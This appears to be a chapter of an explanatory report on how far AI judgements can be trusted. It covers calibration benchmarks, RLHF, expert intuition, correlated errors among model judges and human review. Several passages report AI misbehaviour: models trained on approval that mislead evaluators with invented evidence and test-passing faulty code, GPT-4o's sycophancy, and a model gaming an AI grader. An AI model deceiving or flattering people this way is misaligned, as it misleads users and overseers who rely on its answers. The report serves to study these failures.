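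Newer models vary widely in how well their stated confidence matches their results. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions using the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. Lower scores are better, and someone who guesses among four options and states 25% each time gets 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, although several of them got a reasonable share of the questions right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the more recent models tested, had the worst score, 0.367.

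Models that state similar confidence can differ in accuracy. In a chart-reading quiz that Sánchez ran, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated about 98% confidence on average, but GPT-5.6 Sol was right 97% of the time and Gemini 84%. Claude Fable 5 matched GPT-5.6 Sol's 97% accuracy but stated only 89% confidence on average.

The largest gap between stated confidence and accuracy comes from research mathematics. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in August 2026 to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. Removing those that were already solved or badly stated left 87. The model's estimates averaged 61.7%, which implies about 54 solutions, but it found nine (10.3%). Its Brier score of 0.351 was worse than the 0.25 it would have earned by stating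 50% every time.

Some of that gap probably arose because the model chose the conjectures for which its own estimates were high. The optimizer's curse would then have produced some shortfall even if its estimates were unbiased across all open problems. The model also made these forecasts before attempting any proof, and a model may be better at judging a finished proof than at predicting whether it will find one. Even so, a mathematician who asks a model to suggest promising problems selects in the same way and should expect a similar shortfall.

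### Does stated confidence carry any information?

Calibration and usefulness are different properties. A model that is right 60% of the time and always states 60% is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone decide which answers to check first. Khaitan and colleagues found the reverse, with estimates far too high but in roughly the right order:

| Stated chance of success | Conjectures | Solved |
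|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 |
| 90% or more | 1 | 0 |

The AUC was 0.71. The model solved 4 of the 17 conjectures it had rated at 75% or more, and 5 of the other 70, so someone with a limited budget would have done well to start with the 17.

With only nine successes, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 (no better than chance) to 0.9. Some of the solved problems were also linked, so one idea settled two or three of them. But other tests also found that answers stated with higher confidence were more likely to be right. In the life-expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, the correlation between stated confidence and the actual probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the rest. In the test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 was right more often when it stated higher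 confidence.

There are exceptions. Sánchez reports that models searching the financial documents stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong, and on the Arabic medical questions higher confidence went with lower accuracy. A user has to find out which pattern holds for a particular model and kind of question.

Correcting a model's stated confidence means recording it on questions of the same kind, finding out which answers were right, and using the observed rate instead. On Khaitan and colleagues' figures, a new conjecture in geometric analysis that the same model rates at 85% has about a 3 in 8 chance of being correct, though eight cases give only a rough estimate. The hospital group could build a record like this within days for questions about its own past admissions, but for readmission programmes it would need the results of dozens of new trials.

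## How far can a judgement be trusted that was never compared with outcomes?

Practice improves judgement only if whoever is judging learns how earlier judgements turned out. An AI system may have recommended thousands of hospital programmes, but if nobody recorded what happened in the hospitals that adopted them, the number of past recommendations is no evidence that the next one is good. The same is true of human experts, whom psychologists have studied for much longer.

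### When expert intuition deserves trust

The psychologist Gary Klein studied people such as firefighters, who often make good decisions in seconds. Daniel Kahneman studied professionals whose confident predictions were often little better than chance. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) try to reconcile these findings. They conclude that the likely quality of an intuitive judgement depends on how predictable the environment is and whether the expert has had a chance to learn its patterns. In a predictable environment, what the expert can observe has a stable connection to what happens later. Learning such connections takes long practice with feedback. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that such expertise exists but emerges only under specifiable conditions.

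Intuition can be understood as recognising something in the present case that resembles past ones. If nothing the expert can see predicts the outcome, there is nothing to recognise. If something does predict it but the expert never learns the results, useful and useless signs feel the same. A feeling of certainty is therefore poor evidence of accuracy.

Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century doctor who accurately predicted which patients were about to develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by hand and didn't wash between patients, so he was infecting them himself, and each new case seemed to confirm his skill.

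A nurse who telephones discharged patients hears at once whether each one has understood the prescription, so after a thousand calls the nurse should be good at spotting confused patients. But the nurse never learns whether a patient who stayed at home would have come back without the call, so the same experience may do very little to improve the nurse's judgement of whether the calls reduce readmissions.

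### Does the condition apply to learned systems?

Most of the argument applies to any learner, human or not, because all learners need feedback to tell useful signs from useless ones. A system that forecasts readmissions gets that feedback, since the hospital records who returned. But the records don't include what calling a patient would have changed, so the system has had no feedback on whom to call.

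A language model has read the published results of trials that other people ran, so it has a kind of second-hand feedback that a nurse may lack. But a nurse keeps learning at work, while most models' connections stay fixed after training, so the hospital's results make no difference unless somebody puts them into the prompt or a later round of training. The condition also applies to judgements that the expert can't fully justify, so if a model supplies a proof, a mathematician can check the proof and ignore the model's record.

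With good feedback, a trained system can predict outcomes better than experts. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) measured how often human experts and language models could pick which of two competing research ideas had done better in published tests. On ideas about language processing, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, which is about chance. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on the results of thousands of earlier comparisons was right 64.4% of the time. Leading models without that training did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. The experts had presumably read many papers, but few people write down such predictions and count how many came true.

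### Training on what people prefer

For mathematics and code, developers can often score an answer automatically. For most other questions they ask people which of two answers they prefer, and then train a second network, called a reward model, to predict those choices. In the usual formula, the reward model gives each answer a score r, and

Pr(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A, and a two-point lead for A means an 88% chance. The developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The formula doesn't include whether an answer is true, so truth raises the score only to the extent that the people comparing the answers notice it.

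Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, and raters approve all 60 correct answers and 16 of the 40 wrong ones, for a total of 76. The model could raise that total either by answering more questions correctly or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If raters come to approve 26 of the wrong answers, the total rises to 86, although the model is no more accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports an experiment on whether this happens. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and solve programming problems, using rewards that stood in for human approval. For the passage questions, they tried one reward made for that task and one for general use. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was right, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known answers.

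| Task and reward | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Passages, general reward | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training increased human approval but not necessarily correctness. In the worst case, the evaluators did worse than a coin toss. The share of wrong answers they accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the passages and 18 on the programs. On the passages, they also called wrong answers right with 100% confidence more often. The trained models had learned to select or invent supporting evidence, and to write faulty programs that passed the evaluators' own tests.

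When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models misled people far less often, so the problem came from the reward rather than from extra training itself. The evaluators were in a hurry and would probably have caught more errors with more time, but people who consult a model about a hard question are often in a hurry too.

The same problem has since appeared in a product with hundreds of millions of users. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model flattered people and endorsed poor ideas. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI partly blamed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update had done well in automatic evaluations and user trials, although some expert testers felt that something was slightly off.

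In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than other people did. Participants still rated the flattering answers as better and trusted them more, a preference that a reward model would learn. A manager at the hospital group who tells a model that the phone calls are a favourite project is therefore likely to get a warmer assessment than the calls deserve.

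Developers can replace the human raters with an AI grader, but the model may then learn to produce whatever the grader rates highly. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives one commentator's impression, not a measurement, that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at pursuing high ratings from an AI grader, whether or not the user wants the result.

### Watson for Oncology

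Some systems learn from experts' recommendations without any outcomes. In the 2010s, IBM sold hospitals Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments. Ross and Swetlitz (2018), in STAT's *IBM's Watson supercomputer recommended 'unsafe and incorrect' cancer treatments*, described internal company documents about its training. Engineers at IBM and doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York had trained it on hypothetical patients, from 635 for lung cancer down to 106 for ovarian cancer. The recommendations reflected the views of a few specialists in each cancer.

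A hypothetical patient never recovers or dies, so the software could learn only what those specialists would recommend. In one example from the documents, the software suggested a treatment that included bevacizumab for a man with lung cancer and severe bleeding, although the drug carries a warning about serious haemorrhage. The cancer centre said it believed this suggestion was part of a test, and STAT found no reports of harm to patients.

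Doctors evaluated Watson for Oncology mostly by checking whether it agreed with other doctors. *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations* (Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, 2018) compared the software's recommendations with those of a panel of specialists in Bengaluru on 638 cases and found 93% agreement. A case counted as agreement if the software listed the panel's choice as either "recommended" or "for consideration".

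This is some evidence of quality, because specialists' standard treatments often come from randomised trials. But where the software and the panel agree, using the software changes nothing. It could help or harm patients only in the other 7% of cases, and a measure of agreement can't show which of the two was right there. (Models that learn to copy doctors' diagnoses have the same limitation.)

### The Veterans Affairs contracts

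Watson was trained by cancer specialists, but Sahil Lavingia had no experience in health care or government when he wrote an AI tool in early 2025 to find contracts that the US Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. Lavingia was an engineer working for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting team. Roberts, Coleman and Umansky (2025) obtained the code and the resulting list for ProPublica's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to "Munch" Veterans Affairs Contracts*.

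The tool used a language model to classify each contract as "munchable" or not, based on about the first 10,000 characters, roughly the first few pages. It flagged more than 2,000. It also misread the value of more than a thousand contracts as $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000.

The wrong sums were easy to detect, since the department knows what it pays. A verdict that the department can do without a contract is much harder to check. One flagged contract paid for the maintenance of a gene-sequencing machine used in cancer research. Even the full text of such a contract doesn't show whether anyone else could maintain the machine, or what would happen to the research if it stopped working. To learn how well the tool judged which contracts were unnecessary, someone would have had to follow up a sample of cancelled contracts, but the tool was in use within weeks.

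Lavingia told ProPublica that other people were meant to check the list, and said, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." The department said its own staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. The reporters found that the department had cancelled at least two dozen contracts on the list, including the one for the gene-sequencing machine. It is unclear how much the tool influenced those decisions.

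### TASTE

Researchers sometimes can't wait for outcomes, so they try to measure judgement without them. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) did this in *TASTE* for proposals in AI safety research. Some of that research concerns systems that don't exist yet, so they used the preferences of experienced researchers in place of a known right answer.

A language model wrote 135 proposals, and Baig and colleagues had four of their ten researchers score each one from 1 to 5. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contains 92 pairs for which one researcher was strongly confident after the discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Researchers from outside that discussion agreed with that researcher's choice an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and the other models'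 agreement rates were all within the range that guessing could produce.

The lowest score was about 41%. With only 92 pairs, a score somewhat below 50% can be due to chance, or it can mean that a model consistently favours something the experts don't care about. For example, Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how closely a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. When they hid the question, accuracy on the 18 pairs that shared a question rose by 17 percentage points.

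The labels are judgements that nobody has compared with outcomes. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on only 53% of pairs, hardly more than chance. Agreement was clearly above chance, at 68%, only for judgements made after discussion and with strong confidence, and it was higher still for pairs with the two-point gap. The 77% therefore applies to clear cases that the researchers selected partly because experts agree on them.

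Even high agreement doesn't prove that the experts are right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and two experts each pick it with probability a, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = a² + (1 − a)²

An agreement rate of 77% then means that each expert is right about 87% of the time, while 53% would mean about 62%. But if the experts share a taste for a fashionable kind of research, they could agree on 77% of pairs and still be right on only half of them. We could tell these two situations apart only by looking at the results of the research.

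In 23% of the disagreements in the recorded discussions, the researchers held different beliefs about facts, such as how well a technique would work in new settings. Doing the research could resolve many of these. Another 21% arose because the researchers weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently, which no experiment can settle. In 17%, one of them had misread the proposal.

Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE* objected that the researchers could talk to each other while the models couldn't, and that about ten minutes per proposal was too little to form a considered opinion. One of the test's creators accepted that it would be fairer to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed the proposals. The test is therefore weak evidence that models judge research worse than a single expert does, but better evidence that models should not yet choose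 between such proposals alone.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) compared experts' opinions of research ideas before and after researchers carried them out. They randomly assigned 43 researchers to carry out ideas from either a language model or human experts. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours on the work, and other experts reviewed the results without knowing where the ideas came from. Reviewers had preferred the model's ideas at the proposal stage. After the work, scores for the model's ideas fell significantly further than those for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures. The final scores were still opinions, but the reviewers now had experimental results to judge.

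Judgements of papers can also be compared with later citations. *TastyBench* (2025) ranks papers by how fast they gain citations and asks models to predict the ranking. This avoids relying on a few raters, but citations measure attention, which also depends on fashion, and *TastyBench* itself suggests that the measure is flawed.

### Can skill transfer from problems with answers?

Models have become extremely good at mathematics and programming, where answers can be scored automatically, and some of that skill may carry over to problems where they can't. Reading closely, noticing a contradiction and recalling earlier work help with both kinds of problem. A model that does these things well should avoid the misreadings behind 17% of the disagreements in *TASTE*, and perhaps the 9% in which one researcher didn't know about relevant earlier work. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it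 had more time to reason, and reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

Hall and Myers (2026), in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, compared models with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than the published ones but mostly failed to choose better questions. This is roughly what one would expect if skill transfers unevenly. Textbooks contain fairly clear standards for study design, but it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

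*IdeaTaste* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The models matched the published ideas at only 18% of the human level. This alone shows only that the models' proposals were different, which could be good. But when experts compared proposals with published papers without knowing which was which, the models' proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. The proposals that resembled no human paper did worst. However, expected success is also an untested judgement, and experts may undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

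Strong general ability doesn't guarantee good work on ordinary tasks either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch sets for employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Models do much better when experiments return results. *TasteVal* (2026) tested judgement about which experiments to run in that setting, and the best model beat the human experts. The *TASTE* creator who replied to critics acknowledges that it is uncertain whether this skill extends to questions without feedback. The creator also doubts that improving models on one test without checkable answers helps much with other such problems, because models would probably be much stronger already if it did.

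A model's criticisms of a programme are therefore more useful to the hospital group than its overall verdict. The group can check a claim that a cited trial excluded patients over 80 by reading the trial, but it can't check a judgement that phone calls are better than home visits without trying both.

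## What makes a second opinion independent?

If ten checkers tend to make the same mistakes, their combined opinion may be worth little more than one. The usual formula for how many independent opinions n checkers are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between two checkers' errors. It is 0 if one checker is no more likely to err when another does, and 1 if they always err together. If ρ is 0.6, ten checkers are worth 10/(1 + 9 × 0.6), or about 1.6 independent ones.

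The formula comes from the survey statistician Leslie Kish. If n estimates have errors with variance σ² and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of their average has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. An average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m, and setting the two equal gives m. Suppose the hospital group asks ten models to predict what the readmission rate would be with phone calls, and each prediction is typically off by 2 percentage points. The average would typically be off by 0.6 points if the errors were independent, but by 1.6 points if their correlation were 0.6.

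| Correlation ρ | Worth of 2 checkers | Worth of 10 | Worth of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Any number of checkers is worth at most 1/ρ independent checkers, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. Two checkers with a correlation of 0.2 are therefore worth as much as an unlimited number with a correlation of 0.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula is exact for averages only if all the checkers' errors vary equally. For yes-or-no votes, it is a rough guide.

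### How often models fail together

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine language models from seven families. Each model judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and Kohli scored the verdicts against the majority view of 100 people. The average error correlation was 0.39, which makes the nine models worth about 2.2 independent votes. Their majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Nine independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time.

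Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time. Some of those errors may be harmless, because the test deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. But on two other sets of questions, the best single model beat the panel.

Panels sometimes do better than that. *SynthAVE* (2026) used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check product labels for online shops. The panel was worth only about 2.6 votes by the same formula, but it still beat each of its members. The correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so a new family added more than a new prompt.

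*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared errors, covering more than 350 models. On one public leaderboard, when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. On another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did accurate models from different companies, which are the ones a careful user would pick.

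The 60% is an agreement rate, so it can't be used as ρ in the formula. Suppose two models each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. If their errors are independent, they will both be wrong on about four questions, and ρ is 0 even if they choose the same wrong option on all four. If they are both wrong on 12, ρ is 0.5. If they fail on the same 20 questions but always choose different wrong options, ρ is 1 and the agreement rate is zero. The agreement rate also matters because a user who sees two different answers can tell that something is wrong, but may take two identical wrong answers as confirmation.

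Studies from 2026 found the same pattern in newer models. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. The models that failed on a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 got 84.3% right, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone got 90.5%. Part of that gap arose because the vote included some weak models. Still, for 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given.

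Forecasts resemble the hospital group's problem more closely than legal questions do. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula, the three models are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The typical correlation between human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3, so three people would be worth roughly two. The models are old, and the figure may be different for current ones.

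Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often an entire panel fails. Suppose three checkers answer each question, and four outcomes are equally likely: only the first errs, only the second errs, only the third errs, or all three err. Each checker errs half the time and any two have a correlation of zero, yet all three fail together on a quarter of the questions. Now suppose the four equally likely outcomes are that nobody errs or that one of the three possible pairs errs. The individual error rates and pairwise correlations are the same as before, but all three checkers never fail together.

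Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved the general version of this point and measured it on 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. All 67 failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems, while their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. The 5.2% comes from only 17 problems, so the figure is uncertain. But no method of choosing among the models' answers could have got those problems right, and Chen found that combining models rarely beat the best single one.

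### Asking the same model again

A self-consistency check involves asking a model the same question several times and accepting an answer that recurs. It catches errors that vary between attempts, which is why having each model answer twice removed many of the wrong answers in the experiment by Kalai and colleagues.

A consistency check can't catch an error that the model makes every time. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model gave the same wrong answer in all 15 extra attempts. On errors that varied, a standard consistency check distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92. On the repeated errors, its AUC was 0.36 to 0.54, no better than guessing. This is almost true by definition. More worryingly, larger models made far fewer of the varying errors but about as many of the repeated ones. As models improve,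 the remaining errors may therefore be mostly ones this check misses.

These were open models with at most 72 billion adjustable connections, small by current standards. But Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar problem with GPT-4.1 on graduate-level science questions. Participants in a university course ran each question 50 times. When at least 80% of the answers agreed, the majority answer was right 52% of the time. GPT-4.1's accuracy across all the questions was 48%, so agreement was little evidence that an answer was correct. A smaller exploratory test on three Claude models, including Opus 4.7, suggested the same problem.

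Agreement between repeated answers was somewhat informative in every comparison Ding made, and more so for a smaller model that wrote out its reasoning first. A model that gives different answers to the same question is probably unsure, and repeating the question is an easy way to find such cases. An answer that stays the same still needs another check.

### Models that judge other models

A developer who can't afford human reviewers may have one model mark another's answers. The judge tends to accept wrong answers that it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that, for this reason, judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves. Judges also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because a judge marks a right answer wrong when it would have answered differently.

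Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested nine AI judges on the answers of 39 models. The judges gave a model higher scores the more its mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% to 41%). The researchers also found that models' mistakes become more alike as models become more capable.

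Hiding which model wrote an answer doesn't make that model's review of it independent. *Verification Mirage* (2026) gave models wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a fresh conversation and without naming the model that had written it. The models were still more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models, probably because whatever led a model to the error, such as a misread shadow, misleads it again when it looks at the same image.

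A judge from another model family may not be good enough to catch errors. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), a test on difficult mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't identify the errors in answers from the stronger GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A checker has to be competent and different from the model it checks, and these requirements conflict if accurate models are also the most alike.

### When another model's criticism helps

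Despite these problems, checks by other models often help. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), Lu, Teehan and colleagues had 37 open models solve problems and check solutions. They measured the gain as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the share that were right before checking. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the answers that pass the check are right, the gain is 15 percentage points. Gains were largest when the checker came from a different model family than the solver and smallest when a model checked itself. They were also larger in mathematics and logic than in other subjects.

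*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) selected panels whose members work differently from one another and compared them with equally capable panels. The diverse panels gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. Most of the differences were modest, such as about one question in 100 on a broad academic test. The largest reduction in wrong answers, 4.3 in 100, was on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test. The diverse panels also gave 1.2 fewer right answers in 100 on that test because they more often failed to reach a majority. When a decision could harm someone, avoiding those wrong answers is worth losing some right ones.

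A second model may help more when reviewers list specific errors than when they vote. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written. Two separate reviews by the same Claude model together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 56.7%. That wasn't significantly more than two reviews by GPT-5.4 found, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using two different models. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. This is one small experiment by a single researcher, and some of its records couldn't be verified.

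If fourteen out of fifteen models share a mistake, a majority vote will adopt it. In a review, one correct objection is enough to expose the mistake, provided that somebody can check the objection. This may be part of why ProofCouncil, which has models check one another's drafts, solved more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone, though it also cost far more.

The arithmetic of base rates supports giving more weight to objections. Take the earlier system that endorses 80% of the proposals that work and 20% of those that fail, with a base rate of 10%. Now add a second checker of the same quality, whose errors have correlation ρ with those of the first. Both endorse a working proposal with probability 0.64 + 0.16ρ and a failing one with probability 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Bayes' rule then gives these chances of success:

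| Correlation ρ | Both endorse | First endorses, second rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64% | 10% |
| 0.2 | 51% | 10% |
| 0.6 | 38% | 10% |
| 1 | 31% | Never happens |

When the correlation is high, a second endorsement adds little, but a rejection by the second checker still returns the chance of success to 10% at any correlation below 1. This is because a split verdict has the same probability, 0.16(1 − ρ), whether or not the proposal works. A higher correlation only makes split verdicts rarer. The exact 10% figure depends on both checkers having the same error rates, and a checker that objects to everything provides no information.

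### What human reviewers miss

People learn from different experiences than models do, so their errors should overlap less with a model's. But people also miss many errors. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent papers with planted errors to 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. On the first paper, reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine major errors, or 29%. If reviewers missed errors independently, two of them would find about 49% and three about 64%. But some errors are harder to see and most reviewers will miss those, so the gain from adding reviewers is probably smaller.

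Training reviewers hasn't helped much. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four trials and found no effect of training on the quality of reviewers' reports, though the results varied widely. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, concludes that training may make reviewers slightly better at detecting errors.

Journal reviewers are usually unpaid and busy, and specialists who work through a whole argument can do much better. For example, all three of First Proof's referees noticed that a cited paper didn't contain the theorem attributed to it. The BMJ result is a reason for caution about ordinary reading, the kind of review most AI proposals are likely to get.

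A reviewer who sees the machine's answer first is also at risk of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

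| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a good product's would be. Even so, when the suggestion was wrong, more than half of the very experienced radiologists' ratings were wrong too.

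Knowing about AI's faults doesn't prevent the problem. NEJM Clinician summarises a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training about AI, diagnosed six invented patients. They could consult GPT-4o, and were randomly assigned to a group whose suggestions were error-free or one whose suggestions contained serious errors inserted by the researchers. Doctors in the second group scored significantly lower.

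Evidence from real clinics is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a 2026 trial that compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's assessment of the patient with notes by doctors who didn't. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which suggests that the doctors weren't copying the chatbot. But the notes would also have looked alike if the doctors had ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

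### Why adding a person can make things worse

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled many experiments and found that, on average, a person and a model working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, and the combination often did better when the task was to create something.

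The loss occurs when people can't tell which advice is wrong. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 70%. If the doctor follows the model in four cases out of five but can't tell when it is wrong, the pair will be right 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 70% = 86% of the time. The pair can beat 90% only if the doctor overrules the model mostly when it is wrong.

A trial reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) shows that access to a good model may help doctors only a little. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the 50 doctors scored a median of 76% with a language model and 74% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

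Later studies are more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 study, cites a trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' decisions about patient care, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors have had AI training or when the model is part of a planned workflow. But the study itself found signs of overreliance. How people work with a model may matter as much as the model's ability.

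These results also limit the case for human review. If a model has a long record of being right more often than the available reviewers, letting them overrule it freely will probably increase errors. It is safer to have reviewers report specific faults and to change the answer only after someone confirms one.

### How to set up an independent review

Choosing checkers that are competent and different from the source of the proposal has the most direct experimental support, though nearly all of it comes from tests of models. Five further steps address particular ways an error in a proposal can spread to its review, but the evidence for most of them is indirect.

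1. Reviewers record their own answer, their reasons and their confidence before they see the model's. (Baig and colleagues had researchers score proposals alone before discussing them.) The mammogram experiment shows how much a wrong suggestion can mislead people who see it first. It didn't test whether writing down an answer beforehand protects them, but at least the record shows when somebody has changed their mind.

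2. Reviewers get the raw data and not just the model's summary. The final reports by Miao and colleagues' AI agents showed only one of the 100 statistical models that each agent had tried, and expert panels found no major error in most of the reports they reviewed. That experiment didn't compare reviewers with and without the data, so it supports this step only indirectly.

3. Reviewers don't know who or what wrote the proposal. Models do change their judgement with the label, as their extra confidence in answers marked as their own showed. But *Verification Mirage* shows that a model still favours its own errors without the label, so the reviewing model should also come from another family. First Proof hid the source from its human referees but didn't measure whether this changed their verdicts.

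4. Reviewers have nothing to gain from approval. The closest experiments again involve AI agents, which tended to reach the conclusion they had been given or told to support. Whether a manager's interests affect a review in the same way is a reasonable guess that those experiments didn't test.

5. Each reviewer tries to refute a specific claim. Cochrane found that emails reminding reviewers to check the items on a reporting checklist probably make little or no difference to how complete the published reports are, so a general request to be careful is unlikely to achieve much. A specific assignment, such as finding the hardest step in a proof and reading every source it cites, at least directs attention to where First Proof's referees found the errors. There is no direct test of it among these studies.

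The fifth step requires the reviewer to find a fault, so the reviewer may report a trivial one. The assignment should therefore state in advance what finding would change the decision. It should also give the reviewer a realistic chance of refuting the proposal if it is wrong. If a reviewer looks for contrary trials only among the sources the model cited, finding none is very weak evidence for the proposal.

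A group that uses the same checkers repeatedly can measure how correlated their errors are by giving them old proposals with known results and counting how often each checker is wrong and how often two are wrong on the same proposal. If two checkers are each wrong on 20 of 100 proposals and both are wrong on 12, ρ is 0.5. Kim and colleagues similarly recommend checking each judge's marks against known answers, separately for each model it marks.

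### Reviewing the plan to call patients

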